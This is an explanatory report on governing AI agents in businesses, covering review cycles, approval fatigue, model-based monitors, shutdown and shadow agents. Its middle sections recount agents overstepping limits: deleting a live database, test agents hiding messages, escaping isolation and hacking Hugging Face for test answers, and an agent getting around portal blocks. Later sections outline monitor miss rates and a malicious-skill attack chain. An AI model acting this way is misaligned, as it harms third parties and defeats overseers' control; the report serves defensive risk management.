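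Users' control over which model they run can vary within a single product. In May, OpenAI's *Codex Models* said that users of Codex, the company's coding agent, could name a model in a configuration file on their own machines. If they named none, Codex used a recommended default. Users could not change the default for tasks that ran on OpenAI's servers.

Reviewers are best served when a new model stays off until the customer turns it on. OpenAI has done this in some cases. Enterprise owners must enable GPT-6.1 Sol before their staff can use it in Codex, and GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a life sciences model, begins in Enterprise workspaces with a two-week preview for administrators.

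Fixing a version delays the change but doesn't prevent it, because suppliers eventually retire old versions. *The June–July 2026 Model Sunset* (2026), a guide for Codex users, lists GPT-5.2 as deprecated in the API on 8 May, with a shutdown on 10 August. After a shutdown, requests that name the old version fail, so the invoice agent would stop making payments and the company would notice. *The Codex Model Sunset* (2026) tells users who sign in through ChatGPT and accept whatever model it offers that they don't need to do anything, because an earlier stage of the retirement has already moved them. Their work continues without interruption on a model that their employer may never have assessed.

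Notice periods for model retirements vary. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. GPT-4.5 had 30 days' notice and o3 had 90. A company that needs six weeks for a review can't finish one in 15 or 30 days if it starts only when the supplier announces the retirement. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o once before and restored it after some subscribers asked for more time, but a company can't count on that happening again.

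### How much of a version's life a review covers

Suppose that a review takes *D* weeks from the day a version comes out, and that the company uses the version for *T* weeks from the same day. For the first *D* weeks it has no assessment of that version. The share of the version's life under a current assessment is therefore at most

1 − *D*/*T*

or zero if the review takes longer than the version lasts.

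GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April 2026, seven weeks after GPT-5.4, as 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-5.5* reported. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 14 October, according to Releasebot, so it was available there for about 25 weeks. A six-week review would have been complete for at most 76% of that time (1 − 6/25), and a twelve-week review for at most 52%.

The result depends heavily on *T*, which the customer partly controls. The table adds GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI plans to remove from ChatGPT on 23 December, and GPT-5.3-Codex in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. According to *The Codex Model Sunset*, GPT-5.3-Codex became Copilot's default for business customers on 17 May, with support promised until 4 February 2027. The last two rows describe a company that always moves to OpenAI's next main model on the day it appears.

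| Version and period of use | Weeks | Six-week review | Twelve-week review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex in Copilot, from default to end of support | 38 | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT, from release to retirement | 25 | 76% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, from release to planned retirement | 24 | 75% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 until the release of GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 | 45% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 until the release of GPT-5.5 | 7 | 14% | 0% |

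These are upper limits, because a new tool or permission can make an assessment out of date long before the model retires. For an agent that uses the API, however, 25 weeks understates the model's life. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reports that developers can continue to use GPT-5.5 through the API. If it stays available there for a year, an assessment completed after a twelve-week review would cover up to 77% of its life.

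The formula also assumes that the company adopts each version on the day of release, but it could wait until its review is finished. GPT-5.6 Sol came out on 9 July, 14 weeks before GPT-5.5 left ChatGPT. A company with a twelve-week review could have stayed on an older model until 16 July, used GPT-5.5 until 1 October and then moved to GPT-5.6 Sol, without ever running an unreviewed version. Its reviewers would have worked without a break from 23 April to 1 October, and the company would have used each version for less than twelve weeks after it passed review. The schedule works only if the review of a successor starts when the successor comes out. A company that waited for the press reports of GPT-5.5's retirement in mid-September would have had only four weeks to review GPT-5.6 Sol.

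Delaying an upgrade until it has been reviewed has drawbacks. Suppose the new version would save the invoice company $500 a week in clerks' time, so that a twelve-week review costs $6,000 in lost savings. If the only concern is a diverted payment of $60,000, the wait is worthwhile only if it has more than a 10% chance of preventing one. The older version may also be less safe. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* describes that model's safeguards as the company's strongest to date, which is plausible, though it is a supplier's claim about its own product. Some staff will also use the new version before it is approved.

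The weeks before a new model version is assessed are riskier for some companies than for others. A company that uses the version only to draft emails for people to check faces little risk. The risk is greater when the version runs an agent that pays invoices unsupervised, and the company can't yet rely on its own operating record because the version is new.

### Models that the company does not run

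A company has less to review than the pace of model releases suggests. GPT-5.5 came out seven weeks after GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol came out eleven weeks after GPT-5.5. But a new leading model changes the invoice agent only if the company adopts that model or the supplier switches the agent to it.

A new model can still alter the company's risk if a thief uses it. NIST's method includes an adversary's capability in likelihood, and that can rise while everything inside the company stays the same. Happe and colleagues describe what happened to existing hacking agents when a new generation of models came out around November 2025. The makers of one agent, cochise, reported that it had improved by a factor of 16 to 25. If that refers to its success rate, the rate must have started at about 6% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%. The figure is self-reported and comes from a research prototype,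 so it does not justify multiplying every likelihood in the loss table by 16. It does show that an attacker can gain a great deal by changing the model inside an existing tool.

The same applies to the old payment program, which contained no AI. If a new model makes it easier to forge convincing letters from suppliers, attempts to change bank details may become more frequent, whether a program or an agent reads the invoices.

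In the abuse reports that Happe and colleagues reviewed, attackers had used language models mainly to speed up familiar work, such as gathering information, writing malicious software and composing deceptive messages, and seldom for new kinds of attack. This suggests that a company would do better to start by revising its estimates of how often known attacks occur than by rewriting its whole list of threats. However, the reports come from model suppliers and can cover only the misuse that those suppliers detected on their own services. They don't include attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines. These attackers can also keep using a model after its supplier retires it, since nobody can withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

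### The pace of rules and standards

According to Rao and colleagues, the participants in NIST's workshops who raised the pace of change wanted to be able to monitor new features and check them against policy before turning them on. They also asked how to keep technical and policy documents up to date as systems change. Participants were also unsure how far a model could replace people in judging another model's output. One paper in the literature review predicts that standards written today will probably be inadequate within a year.

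The publication's own history shows the problem. The team stopped adding literature in June 2025, and NIST approved the text on 13 February 2026. OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT that same day. The team had used it as one of three models to help draft its categories. The findings are still far more useful than a guide to testing GPT-4.1 would be, because companies still have to compare versions and keep their documents up to date.

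Standards and laws on AI security move no faster. In August 2025, NIST proposed control overlays for AI systems, which adapt its general catalogue of security safeguards to particular uses, including running agents. The European Union has postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Those for uses such as hiring and credit scoring have moved from August 2026 to December 2027, a sixteen-month delay that is nearly three times as long as GPT-5.5 spent in ChatGPT. Those for AI built into regulated products have moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

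An invoice agent would probably not count as high-risk under the Act, so the postponement changes little for this company. A bank that uses a model to judge loan applications, however, will go more months without a binding standard to review against. Slow rules can still be useful, because a duty to keep logs, or to name the person who accepts the residual risk, still applies when the model changes. Rules go out of date fastest when they prescribe a particular test or a fixed list of attacks.

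### Principles that outlast versions

Some safeguards do not depend on the model. Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the permissions its task needs. If the agent's account can't edit bank details, no future version of the model can edit them through that account. Happe and colleagues apply another old security principle, fail-safe defaults, to hacking agents. They say the designer should build the agent so that it cannot extract data or carry out a harmful operation without a person's explicit authorisation.

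Anyone who relies on principles such as least privilege to avoid reassessment has to explain who keeps the list of permissions correct. The agent that invented a purchase order used a permission that complied with least privilege when the company granted it. A more capable model may find combinations of permissions that its predecessor never used, so the same list can allow more harm after an update. The list also grows as the agent takes on more work. For example, the agent will need access to payroll records if staff want it to handle expense claims.

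Firm limits on the agent can shorten the review, although they don't show how often it will make mistakes. If the harness prevents the worst outcomes whichever model is in use, reviewers can concentrate on errors within those limits. Cutting the review of GPT-5.5 from six weeks to two would have raised its maximum coverage from 76% to 92%.

### Reassessing when something changes

A yearly review suits a system that changes about once a year. A company that reviewed its agents every January would never have assessed GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT, which was available only from April to October. The alternative is to decide in advance which events require a new assessment. Rao and colleagues found that participants were still asking whether events or the calendar should determine when reviews happen. Participants also wanted agreed thresholds at which a change in performance would lead to a review or a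 correction.

For the invoice agent, the triggers and responses might be

- a new version of the model or harness: repeat the accuracy and attack tests before switching;
- a new tool or permission: work out what the agent could do with the whole set, including combinations;
- a new kind of document or task: test a random sample of the new work;
- an unusual rise in errors or held invoices: find the cause, and require approval for each payment in the meantime;
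- a published attack on a similar agent, or a marked improvement in attackers' tools: add the attack to the tests and revise the likelihoods.

Each response covers only what the event could have affected, which keeps *D* small. If every event led to a full review, the company would never finish one. Releasebot lists at least 15 notices from OpenAI between 18 March and 24 November. Many would be irrelevant to the company, such as the one about healthcare settings, but somebody has to read them to know that.

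Triggers also fail when nobody notices the event. If a supplier changes a model without notice and keeps the same name, the company can detect the change only through the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent handles 400 invoices a week and normally holds 4% of them, or 16, for a person to check. If the company sets an alarm at 28 held invoices a week, chance alone would set it off less than once in four years. An update that doubled the rate to 8% would set it off in the first week about 80% of the time.

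The company can find out where the change came from by running the same set of old invoices every week. If holds have doubled on live invoices but not on the old set, the live invoices have probably changed. If holds have doubled on both, the cause is more likely to be the model, the harness or a tool.

The company can count held invoices without knowing the right answers, but it needs those answers to track the true error rate. Rao and colleagues cite work showing that correct answers often arrive late, are expensive to obtain or are never available. Rare failures are even harder to track. If an update raised the number of double payments from 25 a year to 50, the company would see about four in an average month instead of two, but it would see four or more in about one month in six even if nothing had changed. It might take most of a year to be sure the rate had risen, and by then the supplier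 could have replaced the model again. An alarm based on counting losses would not work for the $60,000 diversion, which the company expects once in several years. The company therefore has to repeat the attack tests whenever the model changes, and at regular intervals in case it has changed without notice.

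## When agents act faster than people can respond

The company learns from the weekly alarm on held invoices that its agent has changed, but the alarm comes too late to stop an error that the agent repeats all afternoon. The harm from such an error depends largely on the response time, which is the time between the agent's first harmful action and when someone or something stops it.

### Speed, volume and number

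An agent may leave only two seconds between actions, which is too little time for anyone to step in. Volume is a separate problem, in which there are too many actions for anyone to read even afterwards. An agent that handles ten invoices a day in short bursts is quick, but a clerk can check all its work the next morning. Volume also grows with the number of agents. If a company runs a hundred agents and each takes one action every three minutes, no single agent is hard to follow, but together they take about 33 actions a minute.

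A rough estimate of the damage is

damage ≈ actions per minute × response time in minutes × share of actions that are harmful × average damage per harmful action

where the first term counts the actions of all the agents running at once. Suppose the invoice agent takes one action every two seconds, or 30 a minute, and the company needs 15 minutes to notice a problem and stop it. The agent takes 450 actions in that time. If 1% of them are harmful and each costs $400, like a double payment, the damage is

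30 × 15 × 0.01 × $400 = $1,800

Ten such agents would do $18,000 of damage. A single agent whose harmful actions each sent $60,000 to a thief would do $270,000.

A reviewer who needs 30 seconds to approve an action can review 30 in 15 minutes, under 7% of the 450 the agent takes in that time. The company would need 15 reviewers to keep up with one agent. It could instead make the agent wait for a single reviewer, but the agent would then take two actions a minute and lose the speed the company bought it for.

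Real damage rarely grows in a straight line, although the formula assumes it does. Once an agent has misread a rule, the share of its actions that are harmful may jump from 1% to nearly 100%. Damage can also level off when the agent runs out of invoices to pay. The company receives about 80 invoices a working day, so an agent that needs ten actions for each would finish the day's supply in 27 minutes.

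The harmful share is the hardest term to estimate. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* describes a study of about 7,500 runs by coding agents. Three products did more than the user had asked in 5.4% to 27.7% of tests, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% for a fourth designed to ask permission. When the researchers removed one sentence about user consent, the rate for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from zero to 17.1%. These are shares of tests, but the formula uses the share of actions that are harmful. If every run had 50 actions and 17.1% of runs contained one excessive action, only 0.34% of all actions would be excessive, and not every excessive action does harm.

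A faulty conventional script can also send a thousand payments before anyone notices, but people can read its rules before it runs. An agent chooses its actions while running, so people can't review them in advance in the same way.

### Three incidents in 2026

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database on 24 April. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds with a single command. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

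The press reports rest mainly on a post by the founder, Jeremy Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* notes that Crane blamed the hosting provider, Railway, as well as the agent, because Railway's system let one command delete the backups along with the data. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of joining the discussion online.

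The attack on Hugging Face in July took longer to develop. OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, with weaker safeguards than its customers' models have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this sequence:

- 12 May: an agent in a training run leaves a note for other agents in a shared internal service.
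- Late May: an internal team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet.
- 4–5 July: heavy use by the agents knocks out the shared service, and OpenAI opens a security incident.
- 8 July: OpenAI has rebuilt the service, but agents regain internet access and start a new message board.
- 11–13 July: agents break into Hugging Face's systems, looking for answers to their test.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion publicly.
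- 19 July: a security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to begin stopping the tests.
- 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents to the attack.

OpenAI found out that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials involved and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The account of those early weeks is OpenAI's own, because it asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

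OpenAI then searched its records for similar behaviour and found a third case. On 18 June, an agent it had asked to research medical spending was blocked from parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent found a way around the blocks and opened non-public files. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

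The email went to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. They saw it about 36 hours after it arrived, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the time between discovery and notice on "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it later apologised for both the access and its response. The harm seems to have been small. The files held aggregate statistics and internal file names, OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

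### Fast damage and slow detection

| Incident | Length of the harmful activity | When the company running the agent knew | When the affected organisation knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Nine seconds | Within a day | Same company |
| Hugging Face | Three days | Nine days after the attack began | Within five days |
| Medicare portal | A few hours at most, as far as is known | Within eight weeks | After 84 days |

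A single command deleted the PocketOS database, and nobody could realistically have responded in time to save it. The decisive term in the formula was therefore the damage per action rather than the rate of actions. PocketOS needed a control that took effect before the deletion, such as a required approval, a delay or an account without permission to delete.

In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, people had time to intervene. The agents took three days to carry it out and had shown signs of trouble for six weeks beforehand. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system, which uses a model to read the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to catch these behaviours after studying the incident. The monitor was not running on these tests,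 and that is easier to establish than how well it would have performed.

The number of agent actions made the later investigation harder. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) mentions 17,600 of them. One person spending 30 seconds on each would need about 147 hours, or nearly four working weeks, to read them all.

In the Medicare case, the agent apparently stopped once its task was over, so multiplying its rate of action by the 84-day delay would greatly overstate how much it did. The delay still did harm because it left the weakness open to anyone else who found it.

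The invoice company could suffer from either problem. If the agent starts paying every invoice twice, the company loses money quickly, but its bank balance soon shows the loss. If a thief gets the agent to change one supplier's bank details, the company may not find out until the real supplier asks about an unpaid bill a month later, and by then the agent will have sent that supplier's other payments to the thief too. Cutting the time it takes to switch the agent off from 15 minutes to one would save money in the first case but almost none in the second, where telephoning the supplier to check the new details would help more.

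### What human approval can stop

Approval comes before the action, so it can stop a harmful payment however fast the agent works, provided the approver notices the problem. The request must show what the action will do, which can be hard to arrange. At PocketOS, a person approving the command would have had to know that Railway's system would delete the backups too.

People also stop paying close attention to what they approve when they see too many requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Claude Code used to ask before running most commands, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the requests. That figure alone does not prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe. But many users had also arranged to see fewer requests, and a quarter of interactive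 sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see who refuses it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

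Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, a feature in which a model checks each action and blocks dangerous ones. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. A tester had approved 800 of the commands it blocked and refused only six that it let through. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Under these conditions, adding a person to the automatic check improved the result by about half a percentage point.

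Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers worked in an artificial environment where their own code was not at risk. An accountant who is responsible for a company's money might check more carefully. Still, the artificial conditions alone don't easily explain the sharp fall within a session, because they were the same at the start.

In ordinary use, people reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to run a command. Some of the rejected plans must have been safe ones that the user disliked for other reasons. The difference still suggests that people engage more with a few decisions they can understand than with a stream of technical requests.

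Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, who work on AI ethics, think even a single approval request can be hard to judge well. According to Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Jak ludzie kontrolują AI?*, they observe that an approver has to reconstruct a process someone else carried out, and may take fluent writing as a sign of correct work. They propose that approvers state their reasons and assumptions before they can consent, except on minor matters. This would slow each approval, so it suits only companies that ask for few of them.

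The invoice company should therefore choose which actions need approval by how much they could cost and whether anyone could undo them. Looking up a purchase order doesn't need approval. A change of bank details, a first payment to a new supplier or a payment above $10,000 probably does. If 2% of the 450 actions need approval, the reviewer has nine to check, which takes four and a half of the 15 minutes. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a summary of more than 80 comments sent to NIST, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) found that several companies favoured basing approval on the stakes. Docusign, which sells software for signing contracts, gave the example of an agent that renews a million-dollar contract with no checkpoint.

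The company also has to make sure that a person gave the approval. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* points out that the approval record is meaningless if an agent can click the approve button itself. It recommends that high-risk approvals require something the agent cannot produce, such as a fingerprint, and that each approval cover only the exact action the person saw. An accountant's approval of a $900 payment to one account would then not authorize a $9,000 payment to another.

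### Rate limits, delays and automatic stops

A rate limit, which caps how much an agent can do in a given time, is a good safeguard only against errors that somebody will notice soon. Suppose a company could survive losing $120,000 before it responds to a problem, and its largest payments are $60,000. It can then allow two large payments in the time it takes to respond. If it would notice a problem in 15 minutes, it can allow eight an hour, which would hardly slow its work. If it would learn of a diverted payment only after a month, it can allow just two a month, which is too few to do business.

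Delayed execution leaves time between the agent's decision and its effect. The agent schedules a payment, and the harness sends it 24 hours later unless somebody cancels it. If the agent starts paying invoices twice at 9:00 and staff notice at 9:15, no duplicate has left the bank. This brings back the check that the accountant used to make the day before the weekly run. A delay helps only if it lasts longer than the company takes to notice the problem, so a one-day delay does little about a diverted payment discovered after 30 days. The company can make the delay more useful by phoning the supplier during it, and can limit it to payments to new or recently changed accounts so that most suppliers are still paid immediately.

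An automatic stop halts the agent when some condition is met, without waiting for a person. The simplest conditions require no judgement about harm. For example, the harness could stop the agent after 100 payments in an hour, or after an hour on one invoice. Even such a crude limit might have curbed the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI reports came mainly from agents that spent an extraordinary amount of effort on their tasks. Of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board, 93% came from a group that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. A cap on effort would have ended many of those runs, although it would also have ended any that were about to succeed honestly.

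### Monitors that are models

Fixed limits miss harmful actions that are neither frequent nor large, so developers also use models as monitors. These models can read an unfamiliar command or an agent's reasoning and decide in seconds whether to block the action. But like the agents they monitor, they are opaque and non-deterministic, and their behaviour can drift.

Miss rates vary widely between tests. Anthropic's auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, then tested it with synthetic attacks. Auto mode missed 12% in the first round and, after Anthropic improved it, 7% in a second round that included attacks Apollo had held back from the first. But Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped in an outside test of 128 ambiguous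 scenarios. A monitor may do well on plainly dangerous commands and badly on those where the danger depends on what the user meant, as with the invented purchase order.

An agent that looks for another route after each refusal gets several chances. Auto mode returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row. If the monitor misses 11% of dangerous actions, independently each time, the chance that at least one of three gets through is

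1 − 0.89³ ≈ 30%

Anthropic finds that Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed after a refusal, and the figure is too high when Claude does so. The figure is more relevant to an agent under an attacker's control, which may keep trying harmful variants.

Monitors also raise false alarms, which matter most where harm is rare. Suppose a monitor checks 20,000 actions, two of which are harmful. It catches 89% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, an invented and optimistic figure. On average, it will catch 1.8 harmful actions and raise 200 false alarms, so more than 99% of its alarms will be false. If each alarm shut down the agent, the company would soon switch off the monitor. If each alarm went to a person, approval fatigue would return.

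The company can reduce this problem by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. A weak alarm might block a single payment and let the agent continue, while several alarms in an hour, or one about bank details, would stop the agent altogether. OpenAI is building a tiered system like this and aims to eventually shut down severe cases without human involvement.

Monitoring also has to cover the places where agents run. OpenAI had been monitoring many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. It now requires such monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

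### Emergency shutdown

When an alarm turns out to be real, staff must stop the agent completely by halting the loop in the harness, cancelling pending payments and revoking the agent's credentials (the passwords and keys it uses to access other systems). If they only end the program, a second copy of the agent, or a thief who has obtained a key, can keep using those systems.

An agent's key can stay valid for hours after someone withdraws the permission behind it, according to ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?*. An agent that takes 30 actions a minute could take 3,600 more in two hours. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that many of the companies that wrote to NIST want to be able to revoke an agent's credentials at machine speed. A company can measure how long its own systems take to cut off an agent by revoking a test agent's credentials and recording when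 its last successful action occurs.

People often hesitate to stop a working system because a false alarm causes immediate and visible disruption. Since the July attack, OpenAI has therefore told its staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent that takes 30 actions a minute would still complete 900 in that time. The half hour also begins only when the alert reaches someone, and in the Hugging Face attack, the eight days before the alert mattered far more than the last 30 minutes.

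A shutdown can also cause losses. If the harness stops the invoice agent after it sends a payment but before recording the payment, the agent may pay again when it restarts. Anyone who can trigger the alarm could also halt the company's payments at will. A restart brings the problem back if nobody has fixed the cause. After the 4 July outage, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed its tests, and the agents were online again by 8 July. It now intends to specify who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

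### Harm by an authorised agent

Before anyone can follow an incident procedure, someone has to decide that an incident has occurred. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), which governs security at US federal agencies, defines an incident as an event that endangers information or a system without lawful authority, or that breaks the law or the organisation's own security or acceptable-use policies. NIST's guide to incident response, SP 800-61, helps organisations prepare for and handle incidents.

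Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that this framework does not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. Their summary omits the companies' reasoning, but the difficulty may lie in the words "without lawful authority". The agent that invented a purchase order had permission to create orders and broke no law, so whether the event counts as an incident depends on whether the company had a policy against creating an order so that an invoice could be paid.

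A company can therefore apply the existing definition of an incident to its agents by writing policies for them and treating any breach as an incident. But it would have to foresee each kind of misconduct, which is not possible with an opaque agent. A general policy, such as one that forbids an agent from going beyond its assigned task, covers more cases but leads to disputes about what the task included.

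Another approach is to define an incident by the harm it causes. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public record of AI incidents, classes the deletion as an incident because it directly harmed the company and its customers. The classification does not depend on whether the agent had permission. However, this definition would miss the early signs at OpenAI in May, when agents were exchanging messages but had not yet damaged anything.

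How an organisation labels an event also affects who hears about it. The people who led OpenAI's response to the July outage did not know about the message board another team had noticed in May. They closed the security hole and rebuilt the service, which would have been a reasonable response to an ordinary fault. Services Australia rated the Medicare incident as low-impact and worked on verifying and repairing the weakness. It had not contacted Australia's AI Safety Institute by 19 September, when a minister's office asked whether it had.

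Under an ordinary response plan, staff also remove the intruder and replace stolen passwords. When the incident involves an authorised agent, there is no intruder to remove, and changing the agent's password could disrupt other programs that use the same account. Responders need to know who owns the agent, what it was supposed to do, which other agents use the same model and how to stop them all. They also need the agent's logs, because rerunning it may not reproduce what happened.

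The invoice company could define an incident in a way that doesn't depend on permission. It might open one whenever an agent acts outside its task, gets around a refusal or a control, or causes a loss above $1,000. The invented purchase order would then qualify on the day the agent created it, even if the invoice turned out to be genuine.

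## Agents that staff deploy without approval

Responders cannot find an agent's owner or shut the agent down if the company does not know it exists. Suppose an accounts clerk installs an agent on her work laptop to chase missing invoices. The asset register lists the laptop, the clerk and her email account, but not the agent, so nobody has assessed its risks or planned how to stop it.

### What counts as a shadow agent

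Staff brought unapproved technology to work long before AI. *Shadow IT* (2023), guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines shadow IT as the unknown assets that people use within an organisation for business purposes. Examples include a smart doorbell on the office network and company files in a personal cloud account. The organisation doesn't know whether such an asset poses a critical risk or none at all.

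The NCSC regards shadow AI as a form of shadow IT. Professional Security's *NCSC on 'Shadow AI'* defines shadow AI as any use of AI outside an organisation's approved systems and processes. That includes unapproved use of a chatbot that only answers questions. A shadow agent is an agent that staff use for work without the organisation's approval or knowledge. An agent can fetch material by itself and act on it, whereas a chatbot receives whatever staff paste into it.

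Four cases show where the boundary lies.

| Case | Can the model choose actions that software then carries out? | What the company has approved | Shadow agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk pastes an invoice into her personal chatbot account | No | Nothing | No, unless she connects the account to her email or files |
| Clerk installs an agent on her laptop | Yes | The laptop | Yes |
| Clerk builds a workflow on an automation service that the company pays for | Only if the model picks the next step | The service, but not her workflow | Sometimes |
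| Supplier switches on an AI assistant in approved email software | Only if the assistant can do things such as send messages | The software as it was before | Not strictly, since staff did not deploy it, but it may be just as unassessed |

In the third case, the clerk builds a no-code workflow from ready-made blocks. If every invoice goes through the same blocks and the model only copies the amount into a spreadsheet, the workflow is not an agent. It becomes one when she adds a block that lets the model choose between replying to the supplier, forwarding the invoice and scheduling a payment. She can add that block in a minute, on a service that passed its security review years ago.

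The fourth case is common among operators of essential services. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 32 leaders at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations. One complained that suppliers, rather than the organisation, were effectively switching on AI features. Another described staff using approved technology, with data they were allowed to see, in ways nobody had assessed. An approval therefore has to specify what a product may do and with which data.

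### From installation to exposure

The clerk's agent might be OpenClaw, a free program, formerly called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, that spread very quickly in early 2026. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* explains that OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, connects to a language model and can send email or control a browser. Users give it orders through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Slack.

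When the clerk sets up the agent, she connects it to her work email, calendar and shared drive. On each sign-in page she clicks "allow", and the service issues a key that lets the agent use her account without her password. The agent gets whichever of her permissions the key covers. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) describes the agent as inheriting the trust, and the risk, of the machine and of every identity it can use. *The Clawdbot (Moltbot) Enterprise AI Risk* (Balilti, 2026) reports that the agent also keeps its keys in plain text files that any other program running under her login can read.

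From then on, the company's logs attribute the agent's actions to the clerk. If the agent opens a file on the shared drive, the log records her name. It may also record which app held the key, but that detail may be missing if the agent works through a browser in which she has already signed in. After a leak, an investigator might see that 3,000 files were downloaded under her name at two in the morning and reasonably suspect her of stealing them.

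Next, the clerk asks the agent to summarise her inbox every day. Anyone who knows her address can now send text to the model, including hidden instructions. The company's own invoice agent has the same weakness, but engineers have had the chance to build checks around its payments, while the clerk's agent has no checks.

She also installs a skill, an add-on that gives the agent a new ability, from a public registry called ClawHub. Microsoft compares this to installing privileged code and sets out how an attacker might exploit it:

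1. The attacker publishes a skill that looks useful.
2. The user, or the agent itself, installs it.
3. The skill reads the agent's stored keys and changes its saved instructions.
4. The attacker uses the keys through the same interfaces that ordinary programs use, so the activity resembles legitimate automation.
5. To keep his access, he adds a scheduled task or a new permission.

By the fifth step, there may be no malicious program left for a virus scanner to find, because the attacker's instructions are one of the entries in the agent's settings.

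In June the clerk leaves the company and the IT department disables her account, which should stop the agent from reading her email. But she may also have given the agent the accounts team's shared password for a supplier website, and nobody changes it because nobody knows the agent has it. If she ran the agent on her home computer, the agent's memory still contains whatever it copied. Mondaq's *Shadow AI* makes a similar point about chatbots, which staff tend to use on personal devices with personal logins, so company data can leave when the staff do.

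### Permissions that nobody has used

Suppose the clerk's account can open 40,000 files on the shared drive, and she has opened 300 of them in five years. The rest include a salary spreadsheet that somebody saved in the wrong folder in 2019, which she has never had a reason to open. Going through all 40,000 files would take her about 17 working weeks at one minute per file, while an agent that takes two seconds per file would need about 22 hours.

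An employee may be able to open a spreadsheet of her colleagues' wages but neither know it exists nor have time to look for it, which accidentally protects the data. An agent removes that protection without breaking any access rules. If she asks it what the company spends on its Leeds office, it may search everything she can open and include her colleagues' wages in the answer.

One of the Australian leaders described such a case, in which an approved AI tool revealed what other employees were paid. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues point out that a model can also reveal a secret that no single file contains, by combining several harmless files. Access controls apply to each file separately, so they don't restrict what a person could work out from many files together.

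An attacker who takes over the agent gets the same access as the clerk who installed it. With only a stolen password, the attacker would have to search an unfamiliar drive by hand, but the agent can search it for bank details on command. Least privilege would limit the damage only if someone had restricted the clerk's permissions before she installed the agent.

### OpenClaw's security record

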